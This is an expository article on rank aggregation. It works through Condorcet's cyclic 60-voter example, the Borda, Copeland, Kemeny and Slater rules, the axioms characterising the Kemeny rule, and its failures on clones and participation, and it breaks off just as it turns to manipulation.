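# The Kemeny-Young rule and Markov-chain aggregators: combining many rankings into one

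## Rankings, pairwise majorities and cycles

Rank aggregation is the problem of combining several rankings of the same items into one. Elections with ranked ballots are the classic case. The same problem comes up when a hiring committee merges its members' rankings of the applicants, when biologists combine gene rankings from different methods, and when a metasearch engine combines the results of several search engines. The problem belongs to social choice theory, the study of how groups can reach decisions, and computer scientists now work on it too.

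The Kemeny rule selects the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the input rankings. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of items they put in opposite orders. Markov-chain aggregators use the input rankings to set up a random walk from item to item, and rank the items by the share of time the walk spends on each. With three or more items, majority opinions about pairs of items can contradict one another, and any method of combining rankings has to deal with this.

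### Rankings and pairwise counts

A *candidate* is an item being ranked, such as a person, a web page or a policy. A *rater* is anyone or anything that supplies a ranking, such as a voter in an election. *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) treats each search engine as a rater, and also each criterion by which someone might sort restaurants or travel plans.

A ranking puts any two candidates in a definite order, and it is transitive, meaning that if A stands above B and B above C, then A stands above C. The list of all the raters' rankings is called the *profile*. The basic definitions are easiest to state for complete rankings without ties, which textbook elections also assume. Dwork and colleagues point out that complete rankings are unrealistic on the web, because no engine covers every page and engines routinely show only their first few hundred results.

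The *majority margin* of candidate X over candidate Y is the number of raters who place X above Y minus the number who place Y above X. If the margin is positive, X beats Y by majority. With m candidates there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so three candidates make three pairs and five make ten. A *Condorcet winner* is a candidate who beats every other candidate by majority. The term is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician and political philosopher who argued in his 1785 *Essai* that elections should be decided by these pairwise comparisons.

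Barnett, in *The French Connection* (2020), translates Condorcet's opening example. Sixty voters choose among A, B and C. A is the first choice of 23 voters, B of 19 and C of 18, so A wins under plurality rule, which counts only first choices. But all of A's and B's supporters rank C second, and C's supporters prefer B to A by 16 to 2. C therefore beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, while B beats A by 35 to 25. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals, and the majority order is C, B, A, the reverse of the plurality order.

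### A profile with a cycle

Here the pairwise majorities fit together into a ranking. A few pages later Condorcet kept the same first choices, changed the lower places, and got majorities that do not:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 23 | A, B, C |
| 17 | B, C, A |
| 2 | B, A, C |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 8 | C, B, A |

The 23 voters in the first row and the 10 in the fourth place A above B, so A beats B by 33 to 27. B beats C by 42 (23 + 17 + 2) to 18, and C beats A by 35 (17 + 10 + 8) to 25.

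| Comparison | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 33 to 27 | 6 |
| B over C | 42 to 18 | 24 |
| C over A | 35 to 25 | 10 |

So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This is a *majority cycle*, and it leaves the profile without a Condorcet winner, since each candidate loses to one of the others. The majorities are inconsistent with one another even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

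(The example really is Condorcet's, although many readers will know it from the economist Peyton Young, who used the same three counts in *Optimal Group Decisions* (1994). The passage as Barnett translates it contains a slip. It has 17 of B's 19 supporters holding that B is better than C, which all 19 of them must hold, having put B first. The total of 35 to 25 comes out only if those 17 hold that C is better than A.)

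A directed graph makes the cycle visible. Draw a point for each candidate and, for each pair, an arrow from the winner to the loser, with the margin written on it:

A —(6)→ B —(24)→ C —(10)→ A

In a majority graph, a Condorcet winner is a point with an arrow to every other point. If there are no tied pairs and the arrows never form a loop, they determine a complete ranking of the candidates. If they do form a loop, any ranking must go against at least one arrow. The majority who preferred the winner of that comparison can then fairly complain that it ranks below the candidate it beat.

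The cycle is possible because the three majorities consist of different voters. No ranking can contain all three of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", but 50 of the 60 voters (the groups of 23, 17 and 10) hold two of these preferences, and the remaining ten hold one each. This gives 110 agreements in total, split into majorities of 33, 42 and 35. A cycle among three candidates needs at least 93, since each of the three majorities requires at least 31 voters.

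The same arithmetic limits how large the majorities in a cycle can be. Sixty voters can supply at most two agreements each, or 120 in total, so three majorities of more than 40 votes each cannot form a cycle. Condorcet seems to have had something like this in mind when he remarked, in Barnett's translation, that contradictory results cannot arise if one insists on "a plurality of one third". He presumably meant a lead of a third of the votes, which is 20 votes with 60 voters. In the example, only B's majority over C is that large.

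Condorcet also counted that the three pairwise contests among three candidates can come out in 2³ = 8 ways, of which six correspond to rankings and two are cycles. With five candidates there are ten contests and 1,024 possible patterns, of which only 120 are rankings. These counts are a poor guide to how often cycles occur in practice, because the patterns are far from equally likely, and cycles appear to be rare in real elections. But the pairwise method does not rule them out, so a rule meant to work for every profile must handle them.

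### Two simple rules: Borda and Copeland

One way to avoid cycles is to give each candidate a numerical score and sort by it. The resulting ranking may contain ties but not cycles.

Jean-Charles de Borda, Condorcet's colleague and rival at the French Academy of Sciences, proposed such a score in 1770. In its modern form, a candidate's *Borda score* is the number of candidates ranked below it, summed over all raters. With three candidates, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. Young points out that the score depends only on the pairwise counts. A voter who ranks two candidates below A in effect votes for A in two pairwise contests, so A's Borda score is the sum of A's votes against every other candidate. For the 60 voters, A scores 33 + 25 = 58, B scores 27 + 42 = 69 and C scores 35 + 18 = 53, so the Borda ranking is B, A, C.

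A candidate's *Copeland score* is the number of these pairwise majority contests it wins, regardless of the margins. According to Barnett, Condorcet used the vote totals only to decide who had won each pair, while Borda added them up. Ranking candidates by contests won is the textbook simplification of Condorcet's approach, and it omits the procedure he devised for cycles. It does not help rank the candidates in the 60-voter profile.

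| Candidate | First places | Borda score | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 | 58 | 1 |
| B | 19 | 69 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 53 | 1 |

Each candidate wins one contest and loses one, so all three tie under Copeland's rule. The Borda count separates them because B wins one contest by 24 votes and loses the other by 6.

It would be easy to conclude that Borda's rule is the better of the two, and Condorcet had an example ready against that. In Young's retelling, 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack as follows:

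| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 30 | Peter, Paul, Jack |
| 1 | Peter, Jack, Paul |
| 29 | Paul, Peter, Jack |
| 10 | Paul, Jack, Peter |
| 10 | Jack, Peter, Paul |
| 1 | Jack, Paul, Peter |

Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so Peter is the Condorcet winner. The Copeland scores are 2 for Peter, 1 for Paul and 0 for Jack. The Borda scores, however, are 109 for Paul, 101 for Peter and 33 for Jack. Paul comes first because he beats Jack by more (69 to 12) than Peter does. Condorcet thought this absurd, objecting that votes about Jack have no bearing on whether Peter is better than Paul and that a method that relies on them is bound to go wrong.

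Borda's defenders reply that a one-vote lead is weak evidence, and that how each of the two fares against a third candidate is evidence too. The two sides have never settled this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among those who would elect the Condorcet winner, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among those who would elect Borda's.

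### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can avoid every objection of this sort. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), with three or more candidates, no rule can meet all of these conditions: it accepts every possible profile, it always returns a ranking (perhaps with ties), it follows any preference that all the raters share, it does not just copy one rater, and it orders each pair of candidates using only the raters' preferences between those two. The last condition, called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, turns Condorcet's complaint about Jack into a general requirement.

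Sorting by pairwise majority satisfies independence, but for Condorcet's 60 voters it returns a cycle instead of a ranking. Borda and Copeland always return a ranking, but both violate independence. If 12 of the 17 voters with the order B, C, A swap their last two places, their order becomes B, A, C. They still prefer B to A, so A still beats B by 33 to 27. But A now has 37 votes against C instead of 25. A's Borda score rises from 58 to 70 and overtakes B's, which stays at 69. A's Copeland score rises from 1 to 2, breaking its tie with B. Under both rules, the collective order of A and B changes because some voters changed how they rank A against C.

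Every rule fails in some way, so the choice of rule depends on which failures would do the most damage given what the collective ranking is for.

### Compromise or estimate

Young distinguishes two explanations for why raters disagree. The one that has dominated modern social choice theory is that they want or value different things. In that case no ranking is correct, and the aim is a fair compromise. Condorcet instead held that some raters are mistaken about a correct order, the *ground-truth ranking*. The aim is then to find the order most likely to match it.

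Either treatment can suit the same ballots. Young takes Condorcet's 60 votes and supposes that A stands for hiring more police, B for longer prison sentences and C for training programmes for ex-convicts. If the voters are judging which policy cuts crime most per dollar, there is a correct answer, and some of them are wrong. If they are stating which policy they would most like to live under, there may be no correct answer. The rankings are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone which aim is right.

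The aim changes what counts as a good rule, including how it should treat raters of unequal reliability. Fairness between people with different interests is a strong reason to count every ballot equally, but for estimation, equal weight is a sensible default only when nothing is known about who is reliable. Young considers a five-member central bank committee voting on whether to raise interest rates, in which two members have been right 90 per cent of the time and three have been right 60 per cent of the time. If their judgements are independent, the most accurate procedure gives a member who is right with probability p a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). Each of the two better forecasters then gets about 5.4 times the weight of each of the others. This weighting is statistically sound for forecasting inflation, though it would be hard to defend as a way of dividing political power.

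The two aims also differ in how the result can be checked. When the true ranking is known, as it is for a list of countries by population, an experimenter can collect rankings from people who are unsure of the answer, aggregate them, and measure how far the output is from the truth. A compromise can't be tested this way, so the procedure has to be justified by axioms, which are properties that a fair procedure should have whatever the votes are. When the raters are search engines, it is not clear that fairness to them matters, though the people using the results may still want protection against any one engine's biases.

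Young thinks the two aims can be compatible. Under suitable assumptions about how raters make mistakes, both lead to the same method, now called the Kemeny rule, which Condorcet proposed in rudimentary form.

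## The Kemeny rule: the ranking with the least total disagreement

Whether the aim is a compromise or an estimate, it makes sense to look for a collective ranking close to the raters' own. This requires a measure of how far apart two rankings are.

The Kemeny rule uses the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders. The rankings A > B > C and C > A > B disagree about A and C and about B and C, but both place A above B, so the distance between them is 2. The distance is 0 between identical rankings and m(m − 1)/2 between a ranking of m candidates and its exact reverse, which is 3 for three candidates and 45 for ten. It is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other, because each swap changes the order of only one pair. The distance is named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, who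 wrote about it in 1938, though Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, trace its use back to 1750.

The Kemeny objective for a ranking r is the sum of its distances d to the n input rankings:

K(r) = d(r, r₁) + d(r, r₂) + … + d(r, rₙ)

A *Kemeny ranking* is any ranking for which this total is as small as possible.

### Scoring the 60-voter profile

The pairwise counts are enough to work out a ranking's total disagreement. In Condorcet's cyclic profile, the ranking B, C, A agrees with the 42 voters who prefer B to C, the 35 who prefer C to A and the 27 who prefer B to A, for a total of 104 agreements. The 60 voters hold three pairwise preferences each, 180 in all, so the other 76 are disagreements. The last column of the table lists the majorities each ranking goes against, with their margins.

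| Ranking | Agreements | Disagreements | Majorities overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 104 | 76 | A over B (6) |
| A, B, C | 100 | 80 | C over A (10) |
| B, A, C | 94 | 86 | A over B (6), C over A (10) |
| C, A, B | 86 | 94 | B over C (24) |
| C, B, A | 80 | 100 | A over B (6), B over C (24) |
| A, C, B | 76 | 104 | C over A (10), B over C (24) |

The Kemeny ranking is B, C, A, although only 17 voters submitted it and 23 submitted A, B, C. The majority preferences form a cycle, and the rule breaks it by overruling the narrowest majority, A's 33 to 27 over B. The two remaining majorities, B over C and C over A, determine the order.

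Borda's rule also puts B first, but it puts A above C. A's Borda score is higher than C's because A took 33 votes against B and C took only 18. Under the Kemeny rule, once B is ranked above both, those votes do not affect the order of A and C. Swapping the neighbours A and C in the ranking B, C, A changes only that pair, and it loses ten agreements because 35 voters prefer C to A and only 25 prefer A to C.

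There is a limit to how far the two rules can diverge. According to *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), the candidate at the top of the Kemeny ranking always has a higher Borda score than the one at the bottom. The reason is fairly simple. Moving the top candidate to the bottom can't reduce the total disagreement, so its margins over the others must add up to at least zero, which puts its Borda score at or above the average. The same argument puts the bottom candidate at or below it. (Strictly, "higher" needs a unique Kemeny ranking. If there are several, the two scores can be equal.)

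### Kemeny's proposal and Young's part in it

The mathematician John Kemeny proposed the method in *Mathematics without Numbers* (1959) as a way to find a consensus among experts. He began by defining the distance between rankings. As Can and Storcken present it, he set five conditions for this distance, and only one distance satisfies all five. It must be a metric, so it is symmetric, is zero only between identical rankings, and going through a third ranking never makes it shorter. Renaming the candidates must not change it. The smallest positive distance is 1. If two rankings agree at the top or the bottom, those parts do not affect the distance. Finally, if one ranking lies *between* two others, meaning that it keeps every preference they share and contains none that both lack, its distances to the two must add up to the distance between them.

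Can and Storcken proved that the condition about the top and bottom follows from the other four. Their proof also shows why a swap at the top of a ranking adds as much to the distance as one lower down. Two routes of neighbour swaps lead from X, Y, Z to Z, Y, X. One swaps the upper pair, the lower pair and the upper pair again, and the other goes lower, upper, lower. The in-between condition makes both routes equally long, so if an upper swap adds u to the distance and a lower one adds l, then 2u + l = u + 2l, and u = l. A distance that gives a dispute over first place more weight than a dispute over ninth therefore violates that condition.

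A distance does not yet say which ranking is the consensus. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, report that Kemeny took two options from statistics and left the choice between them open. The *median* ranking minimises the sum of the distances, and the *mean* ranking minimises the sum of their squares. They can differ even with five raters. Suppose three submit A, B, C and two submit B, C, A:

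| Ranking | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 12 |

The other three rankings do worse on both counts. The median is A, B, C. The mean is B, A, C, which is one swap away from every rater's ranking. But A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A is the Condorcet winner, and the mean ranks it second. Young and Levenglick preferred the median because it always ranks a Condorcet winner first when there is one, which they say Kemeny had not mentioned. Their argument will persuade people who already accept Condorcet's principle. A supporter of Borda's rule might well prefer the mean, which here is the Borda order.

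"The Kemeny rule" now means the median ranking. The rule is also named after Peyton Young because he and Levenglick proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a short list of axioms, and because his *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988) traced it back to Condorcet.

### The cost of overruling a majority

The table for the 60 voters hints at another way to write the objective. Take a pair of candidates that the raters split a to b, with a the larger number. A ranking that follows the majority has b disagreements on this pair. A ranking that overrules it has a disagreements, which is b + (a − b). So every ranking pays b for the pair, and one that overrules the majority pays the margin as well. Adding up over all pairs gives

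K(r) = (sum of the minority counts) + (sum of the margins that r overrules)

The first term depends only on the profile, so minimising total distance is the same as minimising the total margin of the overruled majorities. For the 60 voters, the first term is 27 + 18 + 25 = 70, and the ranking B, C, A adds a margin of 6, for a total distance of 76. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proves the identity in this way, pair by pair.

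If the majorities form no cycle, the second term can be zero, and the Kemeny ranking is the majority order. Condorcet's first example has no cycle, so its Kemeny ranking is C, B, A, which overrules no majority and has 23 + 19 + 25 = 67 disagreements.

Overruling a majority means reversing an arrow in the majority graph, so the task is to remove every cycle by reversing arrows with the smallest possible total weight. Computer scientists call this the *minimum feedback arc set* problem, where an "arc" is an arrow. Any set of reversals that removes every cycle leaves a graph that we can read a ranking from, and any ranking determines which arrows to reverse.

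The equivalence also runs the other way, because almost any weighted graph is the majority graph of some profile. Young and Levenglick use a pair of ballots that shows how to build such a profile. If one rater submits A, B, C, D and another submits D, C, A, B, then A leads B by 2 and every other pair is level. Enough pairs of ballots like this will produce any set of even margins. Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* that a general method for finding Kemeny rankings would therefore also solve feedback arc set, which is hard to solve quickly.

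With more than three candidates, cycles can overlap, and then it is not always right to break each one at its weakest link. Suppose 64 raters produce these margins:

| Majority | Margin |
|---|---|
| A over B | 10 |
| B over C | 6 |
| B over D | 6 |
| C over A | 20 |
| D over A | 20 |
| C over D | 2 |

A, B and C form a cycle, and so do A, B and D. The weakest link is B over C in the first cycle and B over D in the second. Reversing both adds 12 to the total disagreement. Reversing A over B adds 10 and breaks both cycles, as well as a longer one through all four candidates. The Kemeny ranking is B, C, D, A.

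### The Slater rule

The *Slater rule* (1961) picks the ranking that overrules the fewest majorities, whatever their margins. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) describes it as a "qualitative version of Kemeny". For the 60 voters, three rankings tie because each overrules one majority: A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. The last overrules the majority that prefers B to C by a margin of 24 votes, and it has 18 more disagreements than the Kemeny ranking.

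The two rules can also put the same candidate at opposite ends of the ranking, even with no ties. If A's margin over B in the four-candidate example were 20 instead of 10, the Kemeny ranking would be C, D, A, B. It would overrule B's two 6-vote majorities, because together they total 12 votes, less than A's 20. The Slater ranking would still be B, C, D, A, because that order overrules only one majority.

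If all the margins are equal, the rules choose the same rankings, as Madarasi notes. This happens whenever three raters split 2 to 1 on every pair. The Slater rule is a natural choice when nobody knows the margins, as in a tournament where each pair of players meets once and only the winner is recorded. It is harder to defend with real vote counts, because it gives a majority of one vote the same weight as a landslide.

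### When several rankings are equally good

If one rater submits A, B, C and another submits C, B, A, every ranking disagrees with exactly one of them on each pair. All six rankings have a total distance of 3, so all six are Kemeny rankings. With ten candidates and two raters who disagree on every pair, all 3,628,800 rankings are Kemeny rankings. More generally, Madarasi shows that with two raters, the Kemeny rankings are exactly those that keep every preference the raters share. Peters points out that adding two completely opposed raters to any profile doesn't change its Kemeny rankings, since the two add the same amount to every ranking's total distance.

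With an odd number of raters, no pair can tie, but several rankings can still tie for the least total distance. If three raters submit the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority preferences form a cycle in which every margin is 1, and each of the three rankings has a total distance of 4. Muravyov (2013) warns that the rule can return considerably more than one optimal ranking.

Tied Kemeny rankings can be very different. In the 60-voter profile, suppose the two voters who ranked B, A, C switch to A, B, C. A then beats B by 35 to 25, the same score by which C beats A. The cycle now has two weakest links, so B, C, A and A, B, C are both Kemeny rankings, with 78 disagreements each, even though A is last in the first and first in the second.

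Young and Levenglick handle ties by letting the rule return a set of rankings. A user who needs a single ranking has to break the tie by lot or by another criterion. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) notes more generally that a rule limited to strict rankings must sometimes return several to treat all candidates and all voters alike.

If the ballots contain no ties, some ranking without ties is always optimal under the usual way of scoring ties, which counts half a disagreement when one ranking ties a pair and the other orders it. For the three raters in a cycle, a three-way tie has a total of 4.5, while each rater's own ranking has a total of 4. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) gives a short proof of the general result. If we put a group of tied candidates in some order and then in the reverse order, whatever one order gains over the tie the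 other loses, so at least one of them is as good as the tie.

### Ballots with ties or gaps

Real ballots often contain ties, and Kemeny's own distance allowed for them. It added 2 for each reversed pair and 1 for each pair that one ranking ties and the other orders, so on rankings without ties it is twice the Kendall tau distance. According to Cook, Kress and Seiford (1986), Bogart later extended the approach to partial orders, in which a rater may leave some pairs uncompared.

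Modern versions of the distance add 1 for each reversed pair, a penalty p for each pair tied in only one ranking, and nothing for a pair tied in both. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) reports that the result is a true metric only if p lies between ½ and 1. The lower limit follows from the triangle inequality. The rankings A, B and B, A are at distance 1 from each other, and each is at distance p from a tie, so 2p must be at least 1. If p were 0, the ranking that ties all the candidates would be at distance 0 from every ballot and would always win.

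If the output must be strict, the value of p does not affect which ranking is best, because a tie on a ballot adds p to the total whichever way the output orders the pair. The value matters if the output may contain ties. At p = ½, for a single pair considered alone, a tie is the best choice when the number of raters who tie the two candidates is greater than the margin between the candidates.

Incomplete ballots require a further decision about how to interpret missing candidates. Suppose that the 23 voters with A, B, C had written down only A. If they are taken to rank B and C equal, below A, then A still beats B by 33 to 27 and C still beats A by 35 to 25, but B's lead over C shrinks from 42–18 to 19–18, and the weakest link in the cycle is now B over C. If they are instead taken to have compared nothing, only the remaining 37 ballots count. B then beats A by 27 to 10, C beats A by 35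 to 2, and B beats C by 19 to 18, so the cycle disappears.

| What a blank means | Output | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|
| B and C tied below A | strict | C, A, B |
| B and C tied below A | ties allowed, p = ½ | B and C tied, then A |
| B and C tied below A | ties allowed, p = 1 | C, A, B |
| No comparison | strict | B, C, A |

With the same 60 ballots, A can finish second or last, and B anywhere from first to last, depending on conventions that no voter chose. The right way to read a blank depends on why it is there. A voter who writes down only A presumably ranks A first, but a search engine that doesn't list a page may never have crawled it.

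## The axioms that single out the Kemeny rule, and those it breaks

The best-known argument for the Kemeny rule as a fair compromise is a theorem Young and Levenglick published in 1978. Among rules that assign one or more rankings to every profile, only the Kemeny rule satisfies three axioms.

- *Neutrality*: the rule treats all candidates alike. If two candidates trade names on every ballot, they trade places in the output.
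- *Consistency*: suppose two separate groups of raters use the rule, and at least one ranking appears in both outputs. Then the output for the two groups together must be exactly the rankings that appear in both. Later papers often call this *reinforcement*.
- *The Condorcet condition*: if X beats Y by majority, no output ranking has Y immediately above X. If X and Y tie, then swapping them in any output ranking where they are neighbours gives another output ranking.

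This Condorcet condition requires a Condorcet winner to be ranked first, but it also restricts the ranking when there is no such winner. For Condorcet's 60 voters, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it rules out the rankings BAC, ACB and CBA, because each places a candidate directly above one who beat it. It permits ABC, BCA and CAB but doesn't distinguish between them.

None of the three axioms is redundant. Borda's rule is neutral and consistent but can rank a Condorcet winner second. The Slater rule, which counts overruled majorities and ignores their margins, is neutral and meets the Condorcet condition but is not consistent. It returns all three of the permitted rankings for the 60 voters. If another voter with the ballot A, B, C joins them, a consistent rule must return only A, B, C, but the majorities still form a cycle and the Slater rule still returns all three rankings. A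 variant of the Kemeny rule that counts every disagreement about A and B twice is consistent and meets the Condorcet condition but is not neutral. It raises the penalty for overruling A's majority over B from 6 to 12, so it overrules C's 10-vote majority over A instead and returns A, B, C.

### Adding two electorates together

It is easy to prove that the Kemeny rule satisfies consistency. A ranking's total distance to the combined electorate is the sum of its distances to the two groups:

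K₁₂(r) = K₁(r) + K₂(r)

Let k₁ and k₂ be the smallest total distances that any ranking achieves in the first and second groups. No ranking can have a combined total below k₁ + k₂, and a ranking reaches that bound exactly when it achieves both minimums. So if the two groups share any Kemeny rankings, those are exactly the Kemeny rankings of the combined electorate. The Condorcet condition is just as quick to check, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the total distance by their majority margin and affects no other pair.

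The hard part of the proof is showing that no other rule satisfies the axioms. Young and Levenglick first show that a rule satisfying them can depend only on the majority margins. If every pair ties, the Condorcet condition implies that swapping two neighbours in a winning ranking gives another winning ranking. Repeated swaps reach every ranking, so the rule must return them all. By consistency, adding such a balanced profile to another profile never changes the output. If two profiles P and Q have the same margins, and P* is P with every ballot reversed, then P + P* and Q + P* are both balanced. So P has the same output as P + (Q + P*), which contains the same ballots as Q + (P + P*) and therefore has the same output as Q.

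Once only margins matter, the 60 voters show how the axioms determine a ranking. We can split their margins of 6, 24 and 10 among three simpler electorates:

| Electorate | Margins | Output the axioms require |
|---|---|---|
| Even cycle | 6 for A over B, B over C and C over A | ABC, BCA, CAB |
| B against C | 18 for B over C, other pairs tied | ABC, BAC, BCA |
| C against A | 4 for C over A, other pairs tied | BCA, CBA, CAB |

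In the even cycle, the Condorcet condition allows three rankings. Neutrality makes the rule return all three, because renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the margins unchanged. In each of the other two electorates, one candidate ties with everyone and can be placed anywhere in the ranking. Only the ranking B, C, A appears in all three rows, so by consistency it is the rule's output for the 60 voters, and it is also their Kemeny ranking.

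Young and Levenglick's proof for three candidates uses building blocks of this kind. For more candidates, they treat the margins as coordinates, so each profile is a point in space. By consistency, the points at which a rule returns a given ranking form a convex region, and a flat boundary separates the regions of any two rankings. The three-candidate case and the Condorcet condition then fix the boundary between neighbouring regions. Only the pairs that the two rankings order differently count, and they all count equally, which is how the Kemeny rule compares two rankings. The last part of the proof shows that the rule must return every tied ranking.

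The theorem needs no separate assumption that the rule treats all raters alike, because this follows from the rule's dependence on margins. Young and Levenglick also prove a stronger version in which the Condorcet condition applies only to candidates who tie with every other candidate. This version allows only two more rules, one that always returns every ranking and one that reverses the Kemeny rankings.

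### Consistent rankings, inconsistent winners

The Kemeny rule's consistency does not guarantee that a candidate who wins in two districts wins overall. Suppose 20 voters join Condorcet's 60, and 11 of the newcomers submit B, A, C while nine submit A, B, C. B wins in each group separately, but A wins when the groups are combined.

| Electorate | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|
| Condorcet's 60 voters | B, C, A |
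| The 20 newcomers | B, A, C |
| All 80 | A, B, C |

B wins in each group, but A wins when the groups are combined, beating B by 42 to 38 and C by 45 to 35. This does not contradict consistency, which applies only when the two groups have a complete Kemeny ranking in common. Here both groups rank B first but order A and C differently.

Every rule that elects Condorcet winners has this problem if it outputs only a winner. Young and Levenglick's proof works like the example. When there is no Condorcet winner, whoever the rule elects loses to some rival by majority. The proof then adds a second group of voters, in which the elected candidate narrowly beats that rival and both are far ahead of everyone else. The elected candidate wins in the second group too, but the rival can be the Condorcet winner when the groups are combined. Among rules that output winners and treat voters and candidates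 alike, only scoring rules are consistent. These award points for each position on a ballot, as Borda's does, and with three or more candidates none of them always elects the Condorcet winner.

The two ideas are compatible for rankings because the trick no longer works. Consistency applies only if both groups choose the same whole ranking, including the order of the elected candidate, the rival and everyone below them. Under the Kemeny rule, that ranking has the lowest total disagreement in each group, and therefore in the two groups combined.

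So the theorem is a much better argument for using the Kemeny rule to produce rankings than to elect one person. With three candidates, the choice of winner hardly distinguishes the rule from other methods. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) points out that Condorcet's own proposal for that case agrees with the Kemeny rule and with six other modern methods. Even for rankings, consistency may matter little in practice, since two large groups will rarely produce the same order of 20 candidates. The axiom is powerful because it covers every possible pair of electorates, including the artificial ones in the proof.

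### Groups of candidates and local independence

The Kemeny rule also satisfies the *extended Condorcet criterion*, which requires a group of candidates to rank above all the others if a majority prefers each member of the group to each candidate outside it.

The proof is by contradiction. If a Kemeny ranking placed some outsider above some member of the group, then somewhere from that outsider down to that member, an outsider would be directly above a member. Swapping those two would leave the order of every other pair unchanged and, since a majority prefers the member, reduce the total distance by the margin between them. This is impossible because a Kemeny ranking already has the smallest possible total.

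If the group has one member, the criterion requires a Condorcet winner to come first. If the group has all the candidates but one, it requires a candidate who loses to everyone to come last. The criterion doesn't restrict the order within the group, and it doesn't restrict the ranking for the 60 voters, because no group of one or two candidates beats the rest. Some random-walk methods meet it too.

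A similar argument shows that the Kemeny rule satisfies *local independence*, a weaker form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. By Arrow's theorem, no reasonable rule can satisfy the full condition. Electowiki's *Local independence of irrelevant alternatives* defines the weaker one as requiring that the other candidates stay in the same order when either the first-place or the last-place candidate is removed. Equivalently, any block of consecutive candidates must keep its order when everyone outside the block withdraws.

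The Kemeny rule satisfies this condition because rearranging a block of neighbours changes the order only of pairs inside the block. If the block could be put in a better order by itself, the same rearrangement would improve the full ranking. Young reports that a slight weakening of independence also characterises the rule, which gives a second set of axioms for it.

The 60-voter example shows the limit of this protection. Its Kemeny ranking is B, C, A. If B withdraws, C stays above A, and if A withdraws, B stays above C. But if C withdraws from the middle, A moves above B, which it beats by 33 to 27. A also moves above B after the ballot change that altered the results under Borda's and Copeland's rules. When 12 voters move A above C, A becomes the Condorcet winner and the Kemeny ranking becomes A, B, C.

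Borda's rule fails even the local condition. For the 60 voters, it ranks the candidates B, A, C, but removing C, who finished last, puts A above B.

### Near-duplicates

*Clones* are candidates that every rater ranks next to one another, such as two nearly identical policies. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, call a rule independent of clones if replicating a candidate does not materially affect the rule's result. The Kemeny rule is not independent of clones.

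In Young's crime-policy version of the 60 votes, B is longer prison sentences. Suppose its supporters draft two versions, B₁ and B₂, and every voter puts B₂ immediately below B₁. Each version keeps B's margins against A and C. Ranking both above A would overrule two 6-vote majorities, for a total of 12, while the ranking A, B₁, B₂, C overrules only C's 10-vote majority over A. The Kemeny ranking therefore changes from B, C, A to A, B₁, B₂, C, and prison sentences lose first place because a second version of the same policy is on the ballot.

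The failure comes from adding margins, since a duplicated candidate brings in duplicate majorities. *Ranked pairs*, a rule that Nicolaus Tideman proposed, instead takes majorities one at a time, from largest to smallest, and skips any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. With or without the second version, it accepts B's 24-vote lead over C, then C's 10-vote lead over A, and skips A's 6-vote leads, so prison sentences stay on top. Zavist and Tideman report that ranked pairs is independent of clones in all but a small set of cases, and they add a tie-breaking rule that covers the rest.

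Ranked pairs protects against clones but is not consistent, since only the Kemeny rule combines consistency with neutrality and the Condorcet condition. I expect most organisers to find protection against clones more useful than consistency wherever candidates can enter freely, because entering a near-duplicate is easy. Consistency applies only when two electorates produce identical rankings, which seldom happens. Clone protection matters less when the list of items is fixed, as with a list of countries.

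### When turning up backfires

*Participation* requires that voters never do better by staying at home. The Kemeny rule violates it if voters judge the result by who comes first. Suppose the earlier four-candidate example has 66 raters and C's lead over D is raised from 2 to 4. Three more voters then arrive, each with the ballot D, A, B, C.

| Majority | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|
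| A over B | 10 | 13 |
| B over C | 6 | 9 |
| B over D | 6 | 3 |
| C over A | 20 | 17 |
| D over A | 20 | 23 |
| C over D | 4 | 1 |

As before, the rule can break the cycles by overruling either A's majority over B or B's two majorities. Without the newcomers, A's majority has the smaller margin, 10 against a total of 12 for B's two, so the Kemeny ranking is B, C, D, A. With them, A's margin rises to 13 while B's total stays at 12, and the ranking becomes C, D, A, B. By voting, the three newcomers change the winner from their third choice, B, to their last choice, C.

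The new ranking is, however, closer to the newcomers' ballot overall, disagreeing with it on three pairs where the old one disagreed on four. In general, newcomers who share a ballot can never move the Kemeny ranking further from it. The old ranking had the smallest total disagreement with the ballots before they came, so a different ranking can replace it only if it is closer to the new ballots. Whether the Kemeny rule fails participation therefore depends on whether voters care about the whole order or only about the top of it.

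### Manipulation

Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that a voter wants the output to be as close as possible to her true ranking in Kendall tau distance. A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can ever bring the output closer to her true ranking by submitting a false one.

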